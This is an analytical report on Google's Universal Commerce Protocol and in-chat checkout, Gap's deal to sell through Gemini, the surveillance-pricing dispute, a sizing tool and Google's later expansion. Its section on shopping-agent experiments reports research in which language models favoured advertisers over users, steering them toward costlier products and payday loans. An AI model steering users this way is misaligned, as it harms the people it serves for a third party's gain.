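Google already had another way to buy for a shopper, called agentic checkout, which it launched on 13 November 2025. It makes the purchase on the retailer's own website when the shopper tells it to. The first retailers were Wayfair, the pet supplies shop Chewy, the clothing and homeware company Quince and some Shopify merchants.

With UCP's native checkout, the retailer's server receives the order directly and nobody opens the site. A native purchase therefore doesn't appear in the retailer's statistics as a visit, though an agentic checkout can.

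The names "agentic checkout" and "native checkout" are easy to confuse. PPC Land, for example, describes Google's expansion of UCP checkout in May as moving "agentic checkout" into standard search results. Figures for "agentic checkout" may therefore refer to either system, and only native checkout matches what Gap announced.

### UCP and ACP compared

ACP's role shrank when OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, so the table shows it before and after that change.

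| | UCP in Google's native checkout | ACP in Instant Checkout, until March 2026 | ACP in ChatGPT since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant of record | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |
| Customer data | Retailer gets a rough location first, then contact details at payment | Retailer got most data only after the purchase | Retailer collects data in its own checkout |
| Cart | Several items from one shop | One item | Retailer's own cart |
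| Loyalty | Optional, through a linked account | Not fully delivered | Retailer's own scheme |
| Payment | Google Pay, through the retailer's processor | Token limited to one merchant and one cart total | Methods in the retailer's own checkout |

Gap's reason to prefer Google was its support for carts and loyalty, since the merchant of record is the same in every case. A shopper could not have used Instant Checkout to buy three T-shirts and a pair of jeans with member discounts. UCP made such an order possible in principle, and the later Universal Cart extended the idea to several retailers. ChatGPT's current approach can handle the same order, but only because the shopper pays in the retailer's checkout.

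Retailers receive the details they need to fulfil an order and contact the buyer. Google tells them that they keep all their customer data, but its sample checkout messages contain nothing about the conversation that led to the purchase. A retailer would learn that someone bought a medium grey hoodie but not which other hoodies the buyer rejected, information it might have collected if the buyer had browsed its own site.

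UCP's closest equivalent to Instant Checkout's restricted payment token is AP2, which ties the authorisation to the exact order but is optional for retailers.

PPC Land also says that merchants have to apply and submit their catalogues to use ACP, while UCP lets assistants discover shops on their own. This is true of the UCP standard but much less true of Google's service, where retailers still have to supply a product feed and pass Google's review before they can sell in Gemini.

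## The dispute over prices, personal data and which products the assistant shows

Google's protocol drew criticism on the day it launched. On 11 and 12 January 2026, Lindsay Owens, head of the Washington economic policy think tank Groundwork Collaborative, accused Google on X of planning to analyse people's chats to overcharge them. Her first post had 456,200 views, according to PPC Land's *Google's shopping AI sparks surveillance pricing debate*. Owens was warning about surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to charge people different prices for the same item. She argued that Google could enable this by combining search history, conversations with its assistant and retailers' records.

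Google replied within two days that it forbids merchants to show higher prices on Google than on their own sites. It said "upselling" meant showing shoppers a more premium product, which they were free to refuse. It also said retailers could use Direct Offers, an advertising pilot that shows discounts to shoppers in AI Mode, only to lower a price or add something such as free shipping. Storyboard18's *Google's AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of 'surveillance pricing'* (2026) reports that Google also told TechCrunch that its Business Agent, a chat tool for retailers, cannot use an individual's data to change retailers' prices.

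### What Google's price rule allows

Much of the argument stems from a phrase in UCP's published *Roadmap*, which lists future tools for "personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context". The *Roadmap* does not define "user context" or mention personalised prices, and it warns that the plans are not a commitment. Owens acknowledged on X that she was concerned about these future capabilities.

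Other parts of the protocol do allow prices that depend on the shopper. The August 2026 version of UCP's *Identity Linking Capability*, the specification for connecting a shopper's accounts, gives "personalized pricing" as an example of what a signed-in user can receive. This probably means member prices, which the document mentions elsewhere, but the wording does not exclude other kinds. The "new member" price in Pichai's suitcase example also depends on the shopper.

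Google's rule sets a maximum price, and shoppers can pay different amounts below it. If a hoodie costs $60 on the retailer's site, the retailer can give one shopper in AI Mode a 20% discount, for a price of $48, and charge another the full $60. It could also raise the price on its site to $75 and offer 20% off to everyone except the shoppers it expects to pay in full. Most people would still pay $60 and the others would pay $75, which the rule also allows. CX Network raises a similar concern, that retailers may pay for discounts by inflating their starting prices or charging more for shipping.

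Ordinary sales and loyalty schemes also leave people paying different prices, so the harder issue is how Google and the retailer choose who gets a discount. Google says it will use AI to determine when a Direct Offer is relevant. Swant (2026) pointed out in *Big Tech's AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for 'Surveillance Pricing' Laws* that Google had not detailed the data behind that decision or how it would explain it to shoppers. But Megan Gray, a former Federal Trade Commission lawyer who has criticised Google's advertising disclosures, told Swant it was too soon to know whether Google was doing anything egregiously deceptive. She said upselling was older than the internet and "not the same thing as surveillance pricing".

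Owens took her case to a Senate subcommittee in August. In *Your Data, Their Profit*, Owens (2026) argued that shoppers cannot rely on a rule made by a platform whose paying customers are retailers. She gave the example of a parent who asks Gemini about a child's fever and then tells it to order a thermometer. She said the assistant could recognise the urgency and charge that parent more.

But in a UCP purchase the retailer sets the price, and it would not learn about the fever from Google's sample messages. The retailer would also break Google's rule if it charged more than its website price. The assistant could more easily show the parent a $40 thermometer when a $12 one would do. The rule would not protect the parent, because both prices could match the retailers' websites.

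State laws address only part of this dispute. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices, but Swant found it unclear whether the law applies to prices that one computer sends to another. According to Owens, New Jersey banned retailers in July 2026 from using personal data to set individual prices for groceries and other household essentials. That ban may exclude much of what Gap sells. New York's legislature has passed a broader ban.

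### Senator Warren and the consent screen

On 3 February Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Pichai twelve questions and asked for answers by 17 February. Warren (2026) asked what data Google and retailers would exchange, whether Google would merge Gemini chats with data from Gmail and Maps, and how shoppers could opt out of upselling. She also asked whether shoppers would see prices set for them individually.

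Warren also feared tacit collusion, in which retailers' AI agents keep prices high without any agreement between the companies. In a UCP purchase, the assistant exchanges messages with one retailer, so the purchase does not by itself show competitors each other's prices. But pricing software can already track prices on rival websites, and agents could learn from that data to avoid undercutting one another.

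Parts of the letter overstate the evidence. Warren wrote that Google had "admitted" it would use sensitive data, such as health or financial information, to help retailers upsell. She cited Google's January post on X, but in the passages PPC Land quotes, Google defends upselling as a normal retail practice and does not mention sensitive data.

Warren also wrote that, under UCP's documentation, the ability to choose which retailer data the assistant receives "should be hidden in the consent screen shown to the user". The January version of UCP's *Identity Linking Capability* (2026) applied those words to "scope complexity". A scope is a permission, in this case one that covers six actions, including creating, changing and cancelling a checkout. The document recommended showing shoppers one general line about managing checkouts instead of a line for each action. Warren's paraphrase made this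 recommendation to simplify a list sound like an instruction to conceal a choice.

Her underlying complaint still had some basis. A shopper who sees one general line must accept or reject everything it covers, and the January text also had assistants request every permission UCP might need, even those the retailer did not support. By August UCP had dropped this, and assistants may now request only the permissions they intend to use. Consent screens should group related permissions in a way people can understand.

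Google tells retailers to request the two permissions it requires, to manage checkouts and to read orders, together on one screen. If Gap follows that guidance, a customer who wants member discounts in Gemini but does not want Google to read their orders must either accept both permissions or leave their accounts unlinked.

### What the retailer receives and what Google keeps

Google's public documents answer some of Warren's questions. Google tells retailers they hold the contact and order details they receive at checkout, just as they would after a direct sale. Retailers must still follow privacy and consent rules when marketing to these customers, and Google plans to let shoppers opt in to marketing during checkout. Until a customer opts in, their email address may be of limited use to Gap for promotions.

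Google may also send sellers other information, including fraud risk scores and details of the payment method, according to its payments privacy notice (Google, 2025). The payment details let sellers check whether they accept the card and whether particular benefits or restrictions apply.

Google keeps its own record of the sale on the shopper's "My orders" page until the shopper asks Google to delete it. For a Google Pay transaction, it may also record the time and amount, the merchant, the merchant's description of the goods, and the buyer's name and email address. Google therefore has a history of the shopper's purchases across retailers, each of which sees only its own sales.

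Google treats the conversation separately from the purchase. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google deletes saved chats after 18 months by default, though users can choose another period. Once human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. People cannot avoid this by switching off their history before they shop, because Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* lists having history on as a requirement.

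Google also promises that it does not use Gemini chats to show people ads and that it will tell them clearly if this changes, but the promise does not cover shopping data from those chats. When someone adds a product to Google's shopping cart from Gemini, Google saves the cart and order data to Google Wallet and may use them for advertising, depending on the person's settings. The same applies to Google Pay's transaction history. A shopper who puts a hoodie in the cart may therefore start seeing related ads.

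| Data from a purchase in Gemini | Who holds it | Use for advertising or marketing |
|---|---|---|
| The chat | Google | Google does not use it to show ads |
| Items in Google's cart, and orders | Google; the retailer has its own orders | Google may use them for ads, depending on settings |
| Google Pay transaction history | Google | Google may use it for ads, depending on settings |
| Name, contact details and address | Retailer and Google | The retailer may use them for marketing, subject to privacy and consent rules |

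The Gemini notice does not cover AI Mode, the other place where Gap planned to sell. According to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, people who turn on the Personal Intelligence feature in Search and connect their photo library let Search use some of that data to personalise content, "including ads". A shopper buying the same Gap hoodie could therefore have weaker privacy protection in AI Mode than in the Gemini app.

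### Why one hoodie appears and another does not

Gemini finds products in Google's Shopping Graph. PPC Land reported in January that Gemini matched products to the meaning of a request and that its suggestions did not depend on paid placement. The descriptions that retailers supply therefore matter, which is one reason for Gap to provide its own product data. If a hoodie's description leaves out that it is heavyweight, Gemini is less likely to show it to someone who asks for a heavy one.

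Google says Gemini can also use a shopper's data to personalise recommendations through Personal Intelligence, which lets eligible users connect other Google apps to the assistant. Two people who type the same request may therefore see different hoodies, even if each hoodie has the same price for everyone.

Warren asked how Google would rank its UCP partners against other retailers, citing a €2.4 billion European fine over Google's treatment of rival shopping services. Google tells retailers that adopting native checkout, in which shoppers pay on Google's own screen, does not affect how their products rank. But products with native checkout get a "Buy" button. If two similar hoodies appear side by side and only Gap's has the button, Gap may sell more without ranking higher.

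Google does not publish the weight it gives to price, reviews, delivery time or personal data, so outsiders cannot check its assurance against those weights. Direct Offers also brings advertising into AI Mode, where a paid promotion can sway a shopper even if it has no effect on the ranking. Google named the beauty company e.l.f. Cosmetics and the luggage maker Samsonite among the brands working on the Direct Offers pilot.

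### Experiments with AI shopping agents

Researchers can study product choice more directly by building a mock shop. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduced ACES, a simulator that pairs a shopping agent with a mock online shop. The agent runs on a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text. The researchers control everything in the shop and can test models from different companies in the same set-up.

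In ACES, the researchers vary the shop at random and measure how the agent's choices change. They do not score those choices as right or wrong, because there is no correct answer to which hoodie an agent should buy. In a hypothetical test of whether position matters, they put a grey hoodie at the top of the page in 1,000 randomly chosen trials and at the bottom in another 1,000. The agent buys it 300 times from the top and 200 times from the bottom. Because chance decided everything else about the page, the researchers could attribute the 10-percentage-point gap to position. The same method can measure the effect of any feature they can vary.

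*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) reports that earlier experiments found systematic biases in agents' purchases, and that their choices depended on which model did the shopping. In tests where AI agents negotiated with one another, some overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals. In the paper's own experiment, the agent gets a description of the shopper in words, without explicit numerical limits such as a maximum price. People may well delegate shopping this way, which leaves the agent to judge what such a shopper would spend.

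Because the assistant's choices depend on the model, a retailer's sales could change when Google updates Gemini, even if the retailer's products and prices stay the same. A retailer could also rewrite its listings to suit the current model, though any advantage might disappear with the next one. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* suggests that sellers might use AI agents to do this rewriting.

Commercial instructions can also distort an assistant's advice. Owens told the Senate about *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), in which Wu, Liu and colleagues examined how language models behave when a company's advertising interests conflict with the user's. By her account, the models consistently favoured the company and steered people towards more expensive products and payday loans. This supports her concern about steering more than her concern about personalised prices, because a model can recommend a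 more expensive product without changing its price.

These results are only a rough guide to Gemini. In ACES the agent chooses the product, while a person buying through Gemini normally sees several products, picks one and confirms the order. A bias towards the top of the page would therefore have more effect on which hoodies the person considers than on which one they buy. Gemini also selects from billions of listings before the shopper sees any, a step that a small mock shop does not reproduce. The results on advertising apply to Gemini only if Google gives it similar commercial incentives, and Google's public documents do not describe any such instructions.

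Researchers could test Gemini by sending the same request from many accounts that differ in one respect, such as purchase history, and recording the products and prices each account receives. Owens pointed out that individual shoppers have almost no way to make such comparisons, because they would have to check prices across many users, devices and locations at once.

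## 24 March 2026: what Gap agreed to and what it left open

Seven weeks after Senator Warren sent Google her questions, Gap announced that it would sell through the system she had asked about. Gap Inc. described the arrangement in one short paragraph of its press release. Its chief technology officer, Sven Gerjets, gave the practical details in a CNBC interview and on stage at Shoptalk.

### The terms

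Gemini and AI Mode would show Gap's clothes when they suited a shopper's request. The shopper would pay with Google Pay without leaving the conversation, and Gap would ship the order. According to QOSHE's *Gap brands will soon let shoppers buy directly from Gemini* (2026), a copy of Quartz's report on the CNBC interview, Gap would send Google its product details instead of having Gemini collect them automatically from its website. This would help Gap keep the listings accurate.

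At launch, shoppers would not be able to connect a loyalty account or redeem rewards. Gerjets told CNBC that these features could come later, as the platform matured. CX Dive, a trade publication about customer experience, reported that UCP would let Gap make loyalty and promotional offers. Both reports can be true, because UCP already allowed linked accounts but Gap's first version would not use them.

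| Subject | What Gap or Gerjets said | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "Imminently" | The date |
| Products | Gap supplies the details | How much of each brand's range |
| Payment | Google Pay at first | Which other methods, and when |
| Delivery | Gap ships the order | Delivery charges, and which countries |
| Loyalty | No linked accounts or rewards at launch | When Gap would add them |
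| Fees | Nothing | Whether Google takes a share of each sale |
| Other assistants | Gap wants to sell wherever its customers shop | Whether Google has any exclusive rights |
| Results | Nothing specific to the checkout | Any sales target |

Whether the checkout is worth having could depend on Google's fee. The Keyword, a small trade site, reported around that time that Google charged no additional fee for purchases in AI Mode and Gemini, and Google's help page for merchants doesn't mention one. OpenAI, according to The Keyword, took 4% of sales completed through checkout in ChatGPT. At that rate, Gap would pay $2.40 on a $60 hoodie, on top of card processing costs. But a retailer of Gap's size may have negotiated its own terms with Google, and Google could start charging once it has signed up enough sellers.

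The deal is probably not exclusive, since Gap wrote of selling "across emerging AI-native environments" and any assistant can adopt UCP. But the announcement does not rule out a narrower promise, such as not selling through other assistants for a few months.

The legal notice at the end of the press release lists the benefits Gap hoped to get from its overall AI strategy: improved confidence about fit, AI-ready infrastructure and "measurable productivity gains". The list does not include higher sales. Gap also disclaimed any obligation to update its forward-looking statements, so it had not committed to announcing a launch or a delay.

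### What was live that day

Gerjets told CNBC that the checkout had not yet launched. CX Dive likewise reported that shoppers would "soon" find Gap's products in Gemini, and Chain Store Age's *Gap to deploy two AI technologies* described the company as "set to deploy" the technology.

Two other trade outlets reported that sales had begun. MediaPost's *Gap Becomes First Retailer To Launch AI Checkout In Google Gemini* said customers could complete a purchase in Gemini "starting today", citing the announcement on Gap's website. Neerman (2026), in *Gap first to offer checkout via Google’s Gemini AI platform*, wrote that people could order "starting now".

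Both reports conflict with their own sources. Gap wrote that it "today introduces" the new technologies, which could be mistaken for a launch, but it described the purchases in the future tense. MediaPost repeats that sentence later in the same article. Neerman quotes the CNBC interview, in which Gerjets said the launch was still to come. The checkout was therefore almost certainly not open to the public when Gap announced it.

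There is better evidence of a launch for Etsy and Wayfair than for Gap. In February, Google said that checkout for Etsy and Wayfair products was "rolling out now" to shoppers in the United States. A day later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Launches UCP-Powered Checkout* (2026) reported that Glenn Gabe and Brodie Clark, who follow Google Search closely, had seen the feature, and it included a screenshot from Gabe. Gap's announcement gave no launch date and identified no item that a shopper could buy.

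The site's own writer could not yet see the Etsy and Wayfair checkout, because Google releases such features gradually. A shopper who finds no "Buy" button on a Gap hoodie therefore has only weak evidence that Gap's checkout hasn't launched. A completed order would prove that the checkout was open to at least some people.

### Whether Gap was first

CNBC called Gap the first major fashion company to sell through Gemini, though Gap itself did not claim to be first. MediaPost's headline wrongly called Gap the first retailer to launch there, because Etsy and Wayfair had launched at least six weeks earlier.

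Digital Commerce 360 instead described Gap as following Best Buy, Wayfair and other retailers in adopting UCP. Wayfair's chief technology officer, Fiona Tan, said in January that the protocol would let the company remain the merchant of record "to guarantee the quality of the service" (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). On 3 March, Best Buy was still working with Google on a way for customers to buy in AI Mode and Gemini (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

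None of these three is a fashion company, but some clothing sellers also got involved before Gap. The department store chain Macy's and the European online fashion retailer Zalando endorsed UCP in January, though a company can endorse a standard without selling anything through it. Shopify's *The agentic commerce platform* (2026), published ten weeks before Gap's announcement, comes closer to contradicting CNBC. It named the clothing brands Gymshark and Everlane among those that would "soon sell directly" in AI Mode and Gemini. Both are much smaller than Gap, so the word "major" excludes them. The Keyword reported in an undated article that some Shopify brands, which it did not name, were already selling this way, and a small clothing brand may well have made the first sale.

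Gap was not the first large clothing retailer to agree to in-chat checkout. Microsoft Advertising's *Conversations that Convert* (2026) listed Urban Outfitters and Anthropologie among the sellers available when checkout launched in Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, on 8 January.

CNBC's claim holds up if it means that Gap was the first major fashion company known to have announced checkout in Gemini. CNBC reported that no large clothing rival had disclosed a similar arrangement, but a rival may have signed one without disclosing it.

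### Gerjets's reasons, and how well they hold up

"It's not just keyword search anymore, right? It's conversations," Gerjets told CNBC. PYMNTS quotes his examples of one person asking what to look at for a wedding and another asking which styles would suit a job interview. Neither names a brand or a garment. Someone who searches for "Old Navy jeans" has already chosen Old Navy, but the assistant's answer to the interview question also determines which brands the shopper sees. If it leaves out Banana Republic, Gap may lose a sale without knowing that the shopper was looking.

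PYMNTS found that 41% of consumers had used dedicated AI platforms to discover products. This supports Gerjets's case for giving Google good product data. It is much weaker support for in-chat checkout, because Gap could appear in the same answers with a link to its own site, and Google tells retailers that offering native checkout does not improve their ranking. Axios reported that, on the day of Gap's announcement, Shopify said millions of merchants could now sell through ChatGPT and Gemini while keeping checkout on their own sites.

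In-chat checkout is useful to a retailer only if enough shoppers want to use it, and Walmart's and Etsy's results in ChatGPT were weak. Axios concluded that shoppers still seemed to prefer buying the old way. Those results made success less likely for Gap but did not rule it out, because they came from OpenAI's one-item checkout and Google already held saved cards and addresses for many people. Gerjets left the question of demand open, and according to CX Dive, Gap was still asking which AI features customers would value and whether they would adopt them.

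His second argument was about control. He said at Shoptalk that Gap did not want to "push our customers out to an experience", adding, "We want to maintain the relationship." According to CX Dive, Gap hoped to bring its brands' character into the chat, so that the shopper would be more than an anonymous customer clicking a button.

The launch terms fell well short of that. A member of Encore, Gap's loyalty programme, who has a $10 reward would pay $50 for a $60 hoodie on Gap's site but the full $60 in Gemini, where members can't redeem rewards. Gap's most loyal customers would therefore have the most reason to avoid the new checkout, and those who used it anyway would buy as guests. Gap would still receive each buyer's name and email address, which it could later try to match with its loyalty records.

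The missing link matters less for people who have never bought from Gap, since they have no rewards to give up. If most buyers in Gemini are new customers, Gap could gain from the checkout even in its limited first form. But the company presented the deal mainly as a convenience for existing customers, writing that it would "meet their customers wherever they choose to shop".

Account linking had been part of UCP since its launch, as Search Engine Journal pointed out, so the standard itself was not the obstacle. Either Google's checkout did not yet support the feature or Gap had not finished its own side. Gerjets's comment about the platform maturing hints at the first explanation but is too vague to confirm it. The beauty retailer Sephora took the opposite approach. According to Axios, it was launching a ChatGPT app with its loyalty programme and would add in-app checkout later.

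Gap can make sure that Gemini has the right price and fabric for a hoodie, but it can't decide how Gemini describes the hoodie or which competitor's hoodie appears next to it. Commenting on Best Buy's work with AI companies, an analyst named Geller told Retail Dive that if the assistant becomes the shop, brands "get pushed down the value chain toward fulfillment". Gap's role in Gemini, supplying product details and shipping orders, comes close to that. For now Gap also sells through its own sites, so the danger depends on how many regular customers switch to buying through Gemini.

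Gerjets also argued for moving early. "From my perspective there's a first mover advantage in this," he said, and he warned against starting from scratch once the technology had settled. This argument does not depend on large sales, because Gap can learn which requests lead to orders and where its product data is poor even if few people use the checkout. Google gives retailers statistics on each stage of checkout, which Gap could use for this.

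Waiting has advantages too. Companies that built for Instant Checkout had to change course within months. Five days before Gap's announcement, Gupta said that Google would simplify joining and that Salesforce and Stripe would build UCP into their platforms. That should make the work cheaper for retailers that join later. Gap's lead is therefore valuable only if it learns things its competitors can't learn by watching. CX Dive reported that Gap also saw being early as a way to help shape protocols. But Gap was not on UCP's Tech Council in April, so any influence must come another way, such as proposing changes or working directly with Google.

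The argument is also hard to prove wrong. Gap set no public target, and it could describe almost any outcome as a useful lesson.

### The sizing tool

Alongside the checkout, Gap announced the Agentic Sizing Protocol (ASP), a tool to help shoppers choose a size in the chat. Bold Metrics, a San Francisco company, built ASP, and Gap is a launch partner. Unlike UCP, ASP is proprietary, so Bold Metrics controls it.

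Bold Metrics (2026) introduced ASP on 23 March, the day before Gap's announcement. To turn a shopper's answers into a recommended size, the software works in three steps:

1. Bold Metrics' sizing model takes four to six answers, according to Mastercard's *Bold Metrics*, an entry in the card company's directory of partners.
2. From those answers, the model estimates more than 50 body measurements. Bold Metrics calls the result a digital twin.
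3. The software compares the estimates with data about the garment and takes account of how the shopper likes clothes to fit. Someone may want a jacket loose enough in the chest to wear over a sweater, for example.

The 50 measurements are predictions, so the model will presumably give the same estimates for two people who give identical answers, even if one has longer legs. The advice also depends on Gap's garment data, because a correct waist estimate is little use if the jeans run smaller than their listed measurements.

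CX Dive described a slightly different arrangement, in which customers first set up a size profile with Gap and later ask an assistant which trousers would fit them. That could save regular customers from answering the same questions each time. But the assistant would need a way to find the right profile, and the first version of the Gemini checkout had no link to customers' loyalty accounts. Asking the questions in the chat would also work for guests.

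It is also uncertain whether Gemini would use ASP from the start. Bold Metrics says the tool works with UCP, and Gap wrote that it was building fit guidance into "AI-driven shopping flows", but neither company said Google had agreed to have Gemini call the tool. If Gemini does call it, the shopper's answers about their body will become part of a Gemini chat. The security measures Bold Metrics describes protect the retailer's login credentials rather than the shopper's privacy.

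Returns give Gap a strong reason to try. MediaPost cites a National Retail Federation estimate that shoppers would return 19.3% of online sales in 2025. The estimate covers all goods and all reasons for returning them, so it does not show how many clothes come back because they don't fit.

Bold Metrics advertises an average 17% reduction in fit-related returns in *The Missing Link in Agentic Commerce is here*. The effect may be smaller in practice than it sounds. At the federation's rate, shoppers would return $193 of goods for every $1,000 in online sales. If half of those returns were about fit, an assumption made only for this example, a 17% reduction would lower total returns by about $16, to $177. That would still be well worth having for a business with billions of dollars in online sales.

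The 17% figure comes from Bold Metrics, which sells the tool, and is based on customers' use of its sizing products generally. ASP was too new in March to have a record of its own. Bold Metrics also advertises a fourfold increase in conversion rates. That claim deserves more suspicion, because shoppers who answer questions about their body are probably already thinking of buying, and would convert at a higher rate than other visitors even if the tool's advice were useless. Gap could measure the tool's own effect by offering it to a random half of its shoppers and comparing what each half bought and kept.

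The third advertised figure, a 22% increase in average order value, fits awkwardly with the promise of fewer returns. Bold Metrics says its advice reduces bracketing, in which a shopper orders several sizes of an item and returns most of them. Someone unsure of their size in $45 jeans might order two pairs for $90 and return one. With good advice, they order one pair and keep it. The order value falls by half, but Gap's revenue after returns stays at $45 and the company avoids the cost of handling a return. Sales after returns would therefore measure the tool better than order value.

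## April to November 2026: Google opens checkout to more retailers and countries

Gerjets had hoped that moving early would give Gap an advantage. On 19 May 2026, eight weeks after Gap's announcement, Google said people would "soon" be able to buy goods from Nike and other sellers through its checkout. Clothing sellers in Australia and Canada followed.

| Date in 2026 | Country | What Google announced | Clothing and footwear sellers it named |
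|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | United States | Universal Cart, due in the summer | Nike, Steve Madden |
| June | Australia | Checkout for one item at a time | The Iconic |
| 15 October | United States | Start of the Universal Cart rollout | Nike, Steve Madden, Quince |
| 4 November | Canada | Checkout in Gemini and AI Mode | lululemon, Simons |

### Universal Cart

At I/O, its annual developer conference, Google previewed Universal Cart, a shopping cart inside its own services that holds items from several retailers. Until then, a cart in Google's checkout could hold several items only if they came from the same shop. In *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026), Google promised that people could add products while using Search, Gemini, YouTube or Gmail. PPC Land's *Google's Universal Cart wants to follow you everywhere you shop* describes the cart as a new interface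 for payment and AI systems that Google had already built. The product data comes from the Shopping Graph, which by then had more than 60 billion listings.

In Google's example, a shopper saves a Steve Madden handbag in AI Mode and later adds a Quince sweater and an Ulta Beauty lip gloss in Gemini. All three are in Universal Cart when the shopper returns. The shopper can pay in the cart with Google Pay, if the seller supports it, or transfer the items to the seller's site and pay there. A brand can therefore appear in Universal Cart without offering in-chat checkout.

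Each retailer remains the merchant of record for its own goods. Suppose a shopper buys a $90 handbag, a $50 sweater and a $20 lip gloss from three retailers that each deliver free on orders over $35. The cart totals $160, but the shopper would still pay for delivery of the lip gloss, because that order is only $20. The shopper would also have to return any unwanted item to the retailer that sold it.

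The cart also tracks saved items and alerts the shopper when one drops in price or comes back into stock. These alerts partly replace the abandoned-cart reminders that retailers cannot send before a shopper pays through UCP, but they also make it easier to wait for a sale. If ten people who would have paid $60 for a hoodie wait until it costs $45, the retailer takes in $450 instead of $600 and would need four more buyers at $45 to make up the difference.

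Google built the cart on Google Wallet, so the cart can suggest which saved card to use. A card that gives 5% back at beauty shops would save the shopper $1 on the lip gloss, while one that gives 2% back everywhere would save 40 cents. The cart also displays promotional codes, a feature retailers had wanted in Instant Checkout.

Loyalty benefits have been slower to arrive. In May, Google said the cart would take account of loyalty information and merchants' offers. The functions that *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube* (Rijo, 2026) lists from Google's October launch post include card perks and promotional codes but not loyalty schemes. In November, Google was still planning to add loyalty rewards to checkout in Canada over the coming months. The loyalty benefits that Gap's regular customers lacked in March were therefore still not standard everywhere Google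 offered checkout.

### Australia in June and new retailer tools in September

Google's first expansion abroad was more limited than Universal Cart. Kelly (2026) reported on 19 June in *The Iconic, Kogan test Google's agentic AI checkout* that Australians could buy single items in Search, AI Mode and the Gemini app. The first retailers were Adore Beauty, the online fashion shop The Iconic, the general online retailer Kogan, the hardware chain Bunnings and the pet supplies chain Petbarn.

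The checkout may not have been open to the public at that point. Kelly wrote that Google had launched it but also that the retailers were "trialling" it, while ChannelNews' *Google Taps Aussie Retailers For AI Shopping Checkout Push* said it would "soon launch". As with Gap in March, the announcement date is more certain than the date of the first sale. Google now lists Australia, the United States and Canada as countries where products can qualify for the checkout, but still limits the checkout to selected merchants.

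Walmart's Daniel Danker had blamed the same one-item limit for poor results in ChatGPT. The limit may matter more for clothes than for a phone charger, since someone buying a shirt at The Iconic may well want trousers to go with it.

In September, Google turned to helping retailers get their products into AI answers. MediaPost's *Google Agentic Updates Support Shorter AI Commerce Timelines* (2026) reported on new conversational attributes, which are extra fields in a product's data for details people mention when they talk to an assistant. A retailer might use them to record that a hoodie is warm enough for a November football match, which the usual list of size, colour and fabric would leave out.

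MediaPost also covered AI Performance Insights, a dashboard Google had announced in May. It compares a brand's share of voice, roughly how often the brand appears in AI results, with that of similar brands. This could be more useful to Gap than the checkout, because Gap could see whether competitors were appearing more often, though not necessarily why.

### The United States in October and Canada in November

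In *An intelligent new shopping cart*, Ganapathy (2026) announced on 15 October that Universal Cart was available in the United States in Search and the Gemini app. Google had promised it for the summer. Rijo noted that the launch post did not mention YouTube or Gmail, where Google had planned to add the cart. The post also left out a feature from the May preview that would warn shoppers about incompatible products, such as parts for a custom computer. Google described the cart as "rolling out", so some Americans probably had to wait for it.

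Google extended direct checkout to Canada on 4 November. The first sellers were the sportswear company lululemon, the department store chain Simons, the pharmacy chain Shoppers Drug Mart and some Shopify merchants (Toneguzzi, 2026, *Google expands AI-powered shopping and direct checkout to Canadian consumers*).

As evidence of demand, Google cited an October survey of 1,057 Canadians it conducted with the polling company Angus Reid. Of those planning holiday shopping, 59% expected to use an AI tool for it. But the uses in the survey included finding ideas, comparing prices and setting up a product after buying it. Someone who asks Gemini for gift ideas and then buys at a shopping centre would count towards the 59%, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people want to pay inside the assistant.

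Google plans to add a simplified version of the UCP integration to Merchant Center in 2027, according to *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026). Retailers could then turn on checkout from their own accounts, which would spare them much of the work that early participants had to do.

### How long Gap's lead lasted

Google did not name Gap in the text of its May announcements, among the sellers in its October launch post, or among the first sellers in Canada. Gap could have been selling in Gemini without appearing in the American lists, because they gave only examples. Google wrote in May of "merchants like Nike", and in October it added "many Shopify merchants" without naming them all. The Canadian list is better evidence of Gap's absence, because it names the sellers taking part at the start. Gap has shops in Canada but was apparently not part of that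 launch.

Gap's checkout was announced eight weeks before Nike's. It is harder to tell how much earlier Gap began selling, because Gap gave no opening date in March and Google said only that Nike's checkout was coming "soon". If Gap opened at the beginning of April and Nike in mid-October, Gap had about six and a half months with little competition from large fashion brands, but if both opened in June, it had no lead.

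Even the longer period would have given Gap more chance to learn than to win lasting customers. A shopper can save a Gap hoodie and a Nike one in the same cart if both brands take part, and joining first doesn't make the Gap hoodie more likely to sell. Lululemon's arrival matters particularly for Athleta, Gap's weakest brand, because the two compete directly in women's sportswear.

### What Google stands to earn

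Google has not disclosed what merchants pay or what terms they accept to appear in Universal Cart, according to Rijo. The Keyword reported that Google charges no fee on purchases, but Google can still profit from checkout because many retailers already pay it for advertising.

In *How we're helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026), published on 20 May, Google said retailers that had adopted UCP would soon be able to include checkout in Direct Offers and in Shopping ads on YouTube. A viewer could then buy a jacket directly from an ad. Google also announced that Google Pay would let shoppers pay later through the lenders Affirm and Klarna.

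Easier checkout makes an ad more valuable to a retailer. Suppose a retailer earns $20 on each jacket before advertising costs, and 2% of the people who click its ad buy one. A thousand clicks bring in $400, so the retailer can pay up to 40 cents a click without losing money. If checkout inside the ad raises the share who buy to 3%, the same clicks bring in $600, and the retailer can pay up to 60 cents. Google sells many of its ads by auction, so competing retailers could end up paying Google much of that gain.

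Google announced the Australian checkout at an event for advertisers in Sydney, where it promoted the two businesses together. Kelly reports that Emir Kazavic of the phone company Telstra credited AI Max for Search with helping to raise SIM card orders by 52% and cut the cost of each order by 36%. AI Max is a Google tool that adapts ad text to conversational searches. The figures come from one advertiser speaking at Google's own event, and they are about ads, not checkout.

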